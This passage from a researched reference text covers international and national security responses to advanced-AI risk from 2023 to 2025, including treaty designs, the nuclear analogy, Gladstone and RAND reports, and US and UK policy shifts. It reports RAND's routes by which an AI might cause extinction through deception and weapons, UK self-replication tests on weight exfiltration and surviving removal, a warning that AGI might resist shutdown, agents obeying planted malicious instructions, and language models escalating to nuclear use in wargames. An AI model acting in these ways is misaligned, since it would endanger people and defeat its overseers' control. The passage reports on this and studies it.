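The commission would be harder to run than it sounds. The IPCC's latest assessment drew on about 14,000 scientific papers, but research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce, so a commission would have to encourage the research it was supposed to assess. Ho and colleagues also doubted that a body with broad political membership could agree on much, and thought that smaller, less official panels might move faster. The report that Bengio chaired after Bletchley is fairly close to the work of such a panel.

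They describe a range of options for standards and inspection. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An organization could audit each country's regulators or send inspectors into data centres. The more intrusive the checks, the harder it is to get states to agree.

The two remaining bodies would serve partly as incentives. A state might accept limits on its own AI in return for access to safe systems built jointly, much as the IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy. But a general-purpose model capable enough to be worth having could also be misused. Joint research raises a similar problem, since some of it requires access to the inner workings of models, which companies would rather keep secret.

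Ho and colleagues left the viability of all four bodies open. A month later a partly overlapping group worked out one design in detail. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI and write them into their own laws.
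2. The organization audits how each state regulates its companies, and certifies the states that meet the standards.
3. Certified states refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones. They may also stop selling them advanced chips.
4. A state may have to enforce these restrictions on others in order to keep its own certificate.

Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits each country's safety oversight and publishes the results. If the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the standards, it can bar that country's airlines from flying to the United States, so any government whose airlines want American passengers has a reason to comply.

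Punishing a rule-breaker usually harms the punisher too, so each government hopes that another will do it. The fourth step cleverly addresses this problem. A government that failed to punish would lose its own access to markets, so states would have to conspire to *avoid* enforcing the rules.

Exclusion from markets is a serious threat to a small or middling country. It is much weaker against the United States or China, whose companies build the most capable models, because few governments could do without trade with either. Customs officers can also see where an aeroplane came from more easily than they can tell whether AI helped to design a gearbox. Trager and colleagues leave out military AI because they expect arms control to be slower. They are probably right, but a government could then escape the rules by moving a project to its defence ministry. They wanted a summit to set milestones,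 with agreement on the structure of the regime within six months, but the governments that met at Bletchley that November agreed to continue discussions.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Bremmer and Suleyman thought the nuclear comparison looked "ever more out of date", while Kissinger and Allison thought nuclear history was the best guidance available. Both views can be right, because the comparison fits only some features of AI.

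A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few states can make. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. A handful of companies produce these chips, and developers need thousands of them to train a leading model. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Council already saw the October 2022 chip restrictions partly as arms control, a way to slow Chinese military AI while governments worked out rules.

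This scarcity does not last, though. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. After *t* years, then,

cost = original cost × 10^(−*t*/2)

A model that costs 100 million dollars to train today would cost 10 million in two years and 1 million in four. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it, which nobody can do with uranium. Controls on chips can therefore delay the spread of a given capability but cannot prevent it permanently.

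AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Treaty inspectors can count missiles and detect radiation from nuclear material. Chips give off no such radiation, and a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one running a shopping site. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Baker argued in a 2023 study that states could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear inspectors have coped with, provided that they concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. Secrecy may be the worse obstacle, because someone who knows enough to check a training run may know enough to repeat it, whereas counting a rival's missiles teaches an inspector little about how to build one. Trager and colleagues would avoid this by having each country's own regulator oversee its companies.

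Advanced AI is built by companies, whereas the first nuclear weapons were built by governments. Kissinger and Allison count this as a complication because they expect competing companies to give too little weight to the national interest. But it ought to make oversight easier in one respect, since a government can order a company on its own territory to report what it is doing, as Biden did in October 2023, and has no such power over a rival's army. The government may be less willing to give such orders once its own armed forces depend on the company.

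After August 1945 nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do, and several of the works that Hatz reviews stress that AI has had no comparable event to create agreement about its dangers. But even then, agreement about the danger was not enough to bring governments together. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority take over all dangerous nuclear activity, and the Soviet Union refused. According to a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz summarizes, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. If that reading is right, waiting for an AI disaster to bring governments together would be a poor plan.

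### Lessons from earlier agreements

Hatz's review is the most systematic study of how scholars use the nuclear comparison. She searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history or theory to give advice about AI, then added others from their reference lists. The resulting 43 works cover the early control of a new technology, strategy between rivals, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation.

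Her main conclusion is that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison gives scholars a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, as well as warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. (In one later proposal, rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects.) It also makes radical ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once considered handing the bomb to an international authority.

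These findings are plausible, but Hatz's method favours them. She left out works that discuss the comparison without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations for AI. Those criteria would probably have excluded a short article arguing that the comparison misleads people. A comparison can also stretch the imagination without supporting any particular treaty. Hatz found that most analyses of the IAEA, the agency politicians mention most, stress its limits as a model.

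Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied fewer cases in more depth. They compared five arrangements for technologies with both peaceful and military uses: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports, and the Biological Weapons Convention. They asked what each was for, what powers it had, who governed it, and what happened when a state broke the rules.

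Their first lesson is that verification is essential. Chemical weapons inspectors can arrive at 12 hours' notice, and the state cannot refuse them. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, one of its founding members, ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff until defectors exposed it.

The details of their cases complicate this lesson. An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then confirmed it. No state has ever requested one of the short-notice chemical inspections. So an AI treaty might depend as much on insiders who are willing to talk as on inspectors' rights. Wasil and colleagues also give two explanations for why the United States rejected biological weapons inspections in 2001: that they would have exposed commercial secrets, and that they would have missed determined cheats. Both may be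 true, but the first is a reason to make AI inspections less intrusive and the second a reason to make them more intrusive.

A treaty can do some good even if a state violates it. The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons, but *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, an article in the journal *Orbis*, points out that hardly any state admits to having such weapons and that scientists cannot openly work on them, which probably keeps the weapons' effect on world affairs small.

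The nuclear treaties are in decline. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, notes that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and that Russia suspended its part in New START, the last START treaty, in 2023. The institute still thinks reciprocal restraint could make the AI race safer.

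### Scholars with other priorities

Some scholars thought nuclear weapons were the wrong comparison for AI. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University compares AI to steam power and electricity. He studied three industrial revolutions and found that countries pulled ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, much more than by being first to invent something. Spreading the technology took decades and many ordinary engineers. American factories, for instance, did not get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until around 1920, almost forty years after Edison opened his first power station in New York.

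If AI follows this pattern, no country will win an overwhelming advantage by training the best model a few months early, and governments have less reason to panic or cut corners. That would remove much of the danger of war over AI but do less about misuse or loss of control. A terrorist group with one working copy of a model would not need to wait for AI to transform the economy, and a system could escape its developers' control before any factory had adopted it. Ding and Bremmer seem to disagree about speed partly because they are describing different things. People can copy a model in minutes but may need years to reorganize a business or an army around it.

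AI's general-purpose nature is also the standard argument against banning it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that a ban on all military uses is probably infeasible. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lamberth and Scharre describe the features that make military AI hard to control and suggest steps to improve the chances of later agreements.

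Many who study the military see accidents and the command of nuclear weapons as the urgent dangers. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automated system might have passed the warning on, and so might a tired officer with great trust in computers. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested that kind of trust in a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a machine. People who knew a little about AI were more inclined to over-rely on it than those who knew nothing or a lot. The participants were members of the public rather than trained officers, so the result is at best suggestive of how officers would behave.

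In another 2024 experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider and others put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. No government had proposed to give a chatbot such authority, and the developer of the most aggressive model had not trained it to follow instructions safely. Still, the scenario does not require superintelligence, because existing models could escalate a conflict if a government gave them that authority.

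These scholars rank the nuclear danger higher because the weapons exist and the ways things go wrong are familiar. They do not necessarily think that less is at stake, since a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. Their agenda also gives diplomats something specific to ask for. The Financial Times' *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* recounts that in February 2023 the US State Department put forward 12 non-binding norms for military AI, including one that humans should always control the launch of nuclear weapons. The Americans dropped that norm from the version they opened to other countries in November 2023, but a year later Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not limit what AI systems companies may train.

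None of the works above includes a poll of international relations scholars, so they don't show how many hold each of these views. The best-known survey of the discipline's faculty is run by the Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project at William & Mary, a university in Virginia. Its value here would depend heavily on how the question was worded. A professor who called AI a leading threat might be thinking of drones, faked videos or human extinction, and wording had already affected the answers AI Impacts got from machine learning researchers. A useful question would have to specify the danger and whose survival it threatens.

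## 2024 and early 2025: national security communities assess advanced AI

National security officials also had to decide what AI threatened and whose survival was at stake. Between early 2024 and mid-2025, some of their advisers warned that advanced AI might kill everyone, others warned that the United States might lose to China, and a few warned of both.

### The Gladstone report

The US State Department began looking into catastrophic risk from AI just before ChatGPT came out. In October 2022 its Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which covers chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to monitor AI as well. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on the technology, won the $250,000 contract, according to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

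Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) spent thirteen months on their plan and spoke to more than two hundred people, according to its summary, *Defense in Depth*, including American, British and Canadian officials and people at cloud companies, safety organizations and the leading AI developers. The plan covers loss of control and misuse, which they call weaponization. They thought that competition between companies made both worse, and warned that in the worst case the most advanced systems could "pose an extinction-level threat to the human species", a phrase that CNN and other outlets quoted.

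The government had paid for the report but had not adopted it. The first page carries a disclaimer that the views are not those of the State Department or the US government, and an official repeated this to CNN. Under this reference's criteria, the report does not count as a government naming the danger, because a contractor cannot speak for the department that hires it. Time asked the State Department whether it had decided to monitor AI and got no answer.

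Interviews can reveal what insiders fear, but they are weak evidence of how likely those fears are to come true. Worried employees have more reason to talk than contented ones, and readers cannot check what anonymous sources said. Gladstone also stood to benefit from its own plan, which called for more training of officials, because it briefed officials for a living. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told TheStreet that he found "a lot of hype" in the report but also "a lot of real-world threats" (*Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, 2024).

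Harris and colleagues wanted the government to begin with interim safeguards and export controls. Congress would then create a regulator with the power to license AI development, and a new international agency would eventually monitor compliance abroad. They measured safety by an "AI breakout timeline", the time someone would need to train a system from scratch to match the best existing one. (Nuclear experts use a similar phrase for the time a state would need to make enough material for a bomb.) Under their example rules, someone starting from scratch would need 18 months to train a model like GPT-4, even on worst-case assumptions.

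According to Time, the Gladstone team also recommended making it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, perhaps only a little more than GPT-4 had needed. Under their proposal, publishing the weights of a powerful model might lead to jail. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the training ban "extremely unlikely" to become American policy without some outside shock, and Congress did not adopt it. The team admitted that better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit, as with Biden's threshold. They suggested that the regulator might block the publication of research on efficiency, but conceded that this could be unworkable.

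In the terms of securitization theory, the Gladstone team made a complete securitizing move, but Congress did not accept it.

### Congress asks for a comparison

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, Congress had ordered a wider assessment, covering the gravest risks to civilization. The act made the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for it, and RAND did the work. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) compared AI with five other hazards: nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden and severe climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid and comet impacts. They found that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade, though not because of volcanoes or asteroids.

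Willis and colleagues use "existential risk" for human extinction alone, and "global catastrophic risk" for anything that would seriously harm or set back civilization worldwide. A permanent tyranny would count as existential under Bostrom's definition but only catastrophic under theirs.

A comparison like this lets officials ask whether they are neglecting one danger in favour of another, but the evidence is much better for some dangers than for others. Geologists can count past eruptions and astronomers can track asteroids, while there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. The assessment still had firmer official standing than Gladstone's, because a statute required it and a cabinet secretary was responsible for it.

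### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 a smaller RAND team published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical at the outset. They set out to disprove the hypothesis that "no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat". They defined extinction as the death of every human, so a collapse of civilization with survivors did not count. They examined only whether an AI could kill everyone and did not consider whether it would want to.

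The RAND team began with nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes three ways AI might cause one. A government might deliberately include AI in its nuclear decision-making, an AI might deceive officials with propaganda or falsified data, or it might break into the systems that control the weapons. But the team thought some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland, and the fires would send up less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

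A pandemic looked more dangerous. Suppose a pathogen killed 99.99 per cent of a population of 8.1 billion. The number of survivors would be

8.1 billion × 0.0001 = 810,000

and the team thought that a few thousand people could be enough to revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, the disease would have to spare only about one person in two million. The team judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, but isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to find and kill them afterwards. It would need robots or human helpers to do this at a time when nobody was left to run the power stations and data centres it depended on. The team could not tell whether this route was a likely one, and did not rule it out.

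Their third route was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave somewhere habitable, if only near the poles. Some industrial gases, however, trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Scientific American gives the amount needed as a few hundred megatons, less than the plastic that people make every year. Sulphur hexafluoride, one gas of this kind, traps about 24,000 times as much heat over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide, so 300 megatons of it would be equivalent to

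300 million tonnes × 24,000 = 7.2 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide

or about 180 years of present emissions, all at once. But 300 megatons is also tens of thousands of times what industry now releases in a year. An AI would have to arrange an enormous expansion of chemical manufacturing and hide its purpose from everyone.

The routes could also be combined. A pathogen would not have to be quite as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people had survived, and the next natural disaster might kill off a small, scattered population.

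In every case, the team concluded, an AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over important physical systems, such as chemical plants or weapons;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not notice what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The result was inconclusive, partly because of how the team had framed the question. One sound scenario would disprove the hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it. The heating route came closest to disproving it. In passages quoted by The Sociable, the team accepted this route as a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, but found it unclear what part AI would play. They gave no probability, and Vermeer doubts that such estimates help policymakers.

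The team concluded that extinction could not happen by accident, meaning that somebody or something would have to aim at it. Vermeer accepts that developers might unintentionally build an AI with all four capabilities, so the finding is less reassuring about loss of control than it first appears. He nevertheless opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He prefers measures that would help in any case: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance, and research on AI safety.

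The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study overlooks the decisive event, which is an AI gaining lasting control over humanity. It argues that killing everyone would then be easy, and the AI could take as long as it liked. On this view, the scattered survivors and need for secrecy that made RAND's routes to extinction so hard matter much less. The objection has merit, but it assumes that an AI could gain lasting control, which would require most of the capabilities on RAND's list. An AI with that control might also let people die as a side effect of another project, without having extinction as its objective.

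Others at RAND were already planning for a loss of control. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a RAND witness told a public hearing in March 2025 that AGI might be misaligned and, in an extreme case, resist being switched off. Before the hearing, lawmakers had met privately with US Cyber Command and two Pentagon technology offices. Later that year *Infinite Potential*, which Vermeer co-wrote (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), reported on exercises about a "robot insurgency". The participants' priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, and a detailed plan prepared before the crisis.

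### Aschenbrenner's argument for winning

By the middle of 2024 a different fear was gaining ground, that China might build the most powerful AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for it in June 2024, in a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated AI researchers could then produce superintelligence soon afterwards. His argument about security runs as follows:

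1. Superintelligence would act like billions of scientists and engineers, each cleverer than any person. Applied to weapons research, it could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.
2. A lead of one to three years would therefore be decisive. It might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces, by finding submarines, infiltrating swarms of tiny drones and building far better missile defences.
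3. China could compete. It can make adequate chips and build power stations faster than the United States, and it could steal American algorithms or finished models because the companies guard them badly.
4. A dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent, using robotic police and soldiers that never disobey.
5. A close race would also be dangerous for everyone, since neither side would dare to slow down for safety. A country with a comfortable lead could pause for six months, say, at a critical moment.
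6. A treaty could not remove the danger, because a few months' advantage would be worth so much that each side would expect the other to break out of it.
7. The United States and its allies must therefore secure the laboratories, stay well ahead, and use their lead to impose safety rules on the rest of the world.

Aschenbrenner took loss of control and new weapons of mass destruction seriously, but he treated both as further reasons for the United States to win the AI race. His main concern was the survival of "the free world". Critics have since described the essays themselves as an attempt at securitization, and other writers have argued against racing at all.

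The steps in his argument depend heavily on one another. If superintelligence arrives slowly, or if armed forces need years to build new weapons and learn to use them, a lead of a few months would matter little. His main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which the American-led coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He attributes this difference to a technological lead of 20 or 30 years. The military scholar Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that Iraqi blunders also mattered, and that more skilful defenders with the same equipment would have inflicted much heavier losses on the coalition.

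The fifth step is weaker than it looks, because a government with a two-year lead could spend part of it on safety, but nothing in the argument ensures that it would. The fear of China that justified the race would still be a reason to keep racing. Aschenbrenner also expects the leader to be able to disarm its rivals, which would worsen the security dilemma.

Some signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction were beginning to argue in similar terms. In July 2024 Altman wrote in *The Washington Post* that the choice was between an AI future led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one. Unlike the warning about extinction, which had committed nobody to a policy, warnings about China pointed to several policies that companies could welcome, such as public support for data centres and power.

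### The memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, which his executive order of the previous year had called for. It applied to federal agencies and put no new duties on companies. Biden's first aim was for the United States to lead in developing safe AI, and he wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt it faster so as not to lose ground to competitors. He also gave named agencies jobs that concern the dangers of advanced models:

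| Agency | Task |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (Commerce Department) | Be the companies' main contact for testing, and seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, within 180 days |
| National Security Agency | Build the capacity for classified tests of whether models add to cyber threats, within 120 days |
| Energy Department, mainly through its nuclear security agency | Seek the capacity to test models for nuclear and radiological risks, within 120 days |
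| Energy and Homeland Security, with the institute | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats |

The institute was also to test whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models that could. A security agency would therefore be checking for something close to loss of control, as well as for risks from weapons and cyberattacks. However, the memorandum describes the danger as one to the nation, and is mostly about keeping ahead of rivals and using AI well.

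The American and British institutes published results from their joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December, so the American institute had tested the required two models well before its deadline. Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, before the 120-day and 180-day deadlines.

### A call for a Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further than Biden. Congress set it up in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, and its twelve members advise but cannot make policy. In their annual report of 19 November 2024, the commissioners' top recommendation was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. They wanted multiyear government contracts for AI,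 cloud and data-centre companies, and they wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which moves an order ahead of others in a factory's queue.

The standing commission held public hearings and used research by its staff, but the evidence for this recommendation was thin. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the report did little to show that China's government was racing to build AGI. Some Chinese companies did want to build it. DeepSeek's founder had said that AGI was his goal, and in January 2025 the company released a model that performed about as well as o1 on many tests. The release made a close technological rival more plausible, but it was not evidence of a state programme.

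The wartime atomic bomb project suggests that a government that starts a crash programme because of a rival may find it hard to stop when the rival turns out to be far behind. Many of the scientists who built the bomb feared that Germany would have it first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but the work continued.

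Like Yudkowsky in 2023, the commissioners asked for an exceptional measure, but they wanted the government to build the technology that he wanted it to ban. Congress did not create the programme they described.

### Advisers who counted more than one danger

In late 2024, Bengio wrote *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* for a similar audience, the Aspen Strategy Group, which is a forum on foreign policy and security. He described four kinds of threat: adversaries might use AI for mass destruction, AI might undermine democracy through persuasion, whoever controlled the first superintelligence might escape the rule of law, and people might lose control of AI altogether. He then asked whether a remedy for one threat would worsen the others.

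Bengio agreed with Aschenbrenner that the first superintelligence could bring overwhelming power, but he did not assume that power would be safe in American hands. A company might gain it, or a leader who used it to overthrow his own country's constitution. Racing might reduce the risk of an adversary getting there first while increasing other threats. He also feared that a nuclear-armed regime would do almost anything to avoid losing.

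Bengio argued that governments should pay for research into AI with safety guarantees and take much more control over the leading projects, perhaps through partnerships with the companies. He also proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in different countries under shared governance, so that no single government could seize the result. But sharing capable systems may also spread dangerous ones, as Ho and colleagues had found with joint development. Bengio acknowledged that there was not yet a reliable way to verify an AI treaty. He hoped that mechanisms built into chips could provide one, but he did not claim that they were ready.

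Canadian officials considered a similar range of dangers at a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, hosted about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The workshop report, *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026), describes five possible worlds in 2030 that differ in how capable AI has become, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

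| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI stall | About as capable as today, and easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI | People gradually give up decisions to machines |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | A war fought at machine speed |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue superintelligence | At least one that nobody can control | The end of humanity |

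Scenario exercises can show that a plan would work in one future and fail in another, though they do not measure how likely each future is. Aschenbrenner's plan is meant to reach the fourth world with the right country in charge, while the workshop report treats that world as dangerous whichever country leads. The report's recommendations include preventing anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has found the risk tolerable. It also suggests that smaller states prepare agreements that the leading powers could join later, which is about as much as Canada could do alone.

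Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that the final text may not reflect the views of every participant or organization. The Canadian government had therefore taken part in discussing human extinction as a security problem without adopting the report's answers.

### Washington and Beijing talk

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the AI talks that Biden and Xi had agreed to hold. The White House and the State Department sent officials, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. According to the American account, each side explained its approach to AI safety and risk, and the Americans raised China's misuse of the technology. According to the Chinese account, China protested against American restrictions on AI. US officials had said beforehand that those restrictions were not up for negotiation. The governments issued no joint statement and held no second round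 while Biden was president.

It was still the first official meeting between the two governments devoted to AI, so it counts as the start of an exchange. But the chip controls already divided the two sides.

Biden and Xi agreed on a narrower point when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, three days before the commission published its call for a Manhattan Project. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not previously done so in public.

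The promise was easy for both leaders to make, since neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. It has no means of verification. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warnings and advice a president might rely on, so a false alarm like the one Petrov caught in 1983 could still mislead the person formally in charge. Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, was not a party to the statement.

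## 2025: official language changes in Washington, London, Paris and Beijing

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. American companies no longer had to tell the government about their largest training runs or their dangerous test results. By June, Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Chinese regulators, meanwhile, were writing about loss of control over AI more plainly than before.

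### Trump revokes Biden's order

Trump revoked Biden's AI order and 77 other actions in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He complained in it about diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules, but gave no reason for cancelling the AI order. He also told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda, including the one from October 2024 on testing advanced models.

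The White House gave its reasons three days later in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025). It called Biden's order "dangerous", saying it hindered innovation and imposed "unnecessary government control" on AI development. Trump's new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump also asked for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

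Trump's new order does not mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control, the dangers that prompted Biden's reporting rule. It mentions national security only as something that American dominance would promote. But Trump told Congress in March that he was continuing the 2015 national emergency over cyberattacks, so the emergency powers Biden had used for part of his AI policy were still available.

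### Vance in Paris

The third summit in the series that began at Bletchley took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and its French hosts renamed it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He said the future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

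Vance also raised the 2023 objection about regulatory capture. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That was a fair question to put to OpenAI, though an incumbent's self-interest would not explain why Hinton or Bengio wanted rules.

He kept only the dangers that came from hostile states. He accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to improve their military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to keep adversaries from getting capabilities "that threaten all of our people". That phrase might cover biological weapons, but he did not mention them or AI escaping human control. The dangers he added were censorship, ideological bias and foreign regulators who were "tightening the screws" on American companies.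 RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) quotes him conceding in the same speech that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. The United States and Britain refused to sign, "apparently for contrary reasons", according to the Law Gazette. The Americans gave no reasons. A British spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". In July a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), gave a fellow peer the same explanation in almost the same words.

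Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was among those who doubted this explanation. He said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was hard to find anything in the text that the British government disagreed with. The stated reason does fit the declaration, which contains little on security. But Britain had accepted a non-binding text at Bletchley in 2023, and in Paris it signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. It may well have refused partly to avoid being seen opposing Washington three weeks into Trump's term, although the prime minister's spokesman told reporters that he was not aware of the American position.

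DW reported that President Emmanuel Macron said in his closing address, after Vance had left, that he too wanted to cut red tape but that trustworthy AI needed regulation. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it had shown too little urgency about the risks of fast progress. Three Oxford scholars of ethics and law, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, also saw a missed opportunity in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, but they welcomed the declaration's shift away from the earlier emphasis on AI safety.

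### The institutes after their new names

Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. His department said the institute would study how people might use AI to make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would work with the Home Office on fraud and child abuse images. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

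In April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself and keep running without permission. The tests cover the skills this would require, such as obtaining money and computing power, getting model weights off a machine, and surviving attempts at removal. In 15 of the 20 families of tasks, the best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts. It still did badly at passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies, and the institute concluded that no model yet posed a credible threat of replicating itself. In December the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent in 2025, in simplified settings. It had also started a £15 million fund for alignment research with Canadian and private partners.

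The American institute changed more. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in rivals' systems. He also told it to resist foreign regulation of American products.

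Its best-known publication that year was an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks, which matters to anyone who gives an agent access to email or a bank account. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. The center also counted how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives. The center had orders to promote American AI, so there is good reason to want someone else to repeat the tests.

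The center also tested American systems. With the British institute, it found security flaws in an OpenAI agent, which OpenAI fixed, and both bodies tested safeguards against biological misuse. But Lutnick's list left out the danger that a model might act on its own against its operators, which Biden's memorandum had required the center's predecessor to test for.

### The AI Action Plan

Trump's advisers published their AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The law firm Skadden's guide, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), summarizes the plan's themes as deregulation, permitting, procurement and export control, with the aim of "American domination of AI technologies". The plan has more than 90 recommendations, most of them about growth.

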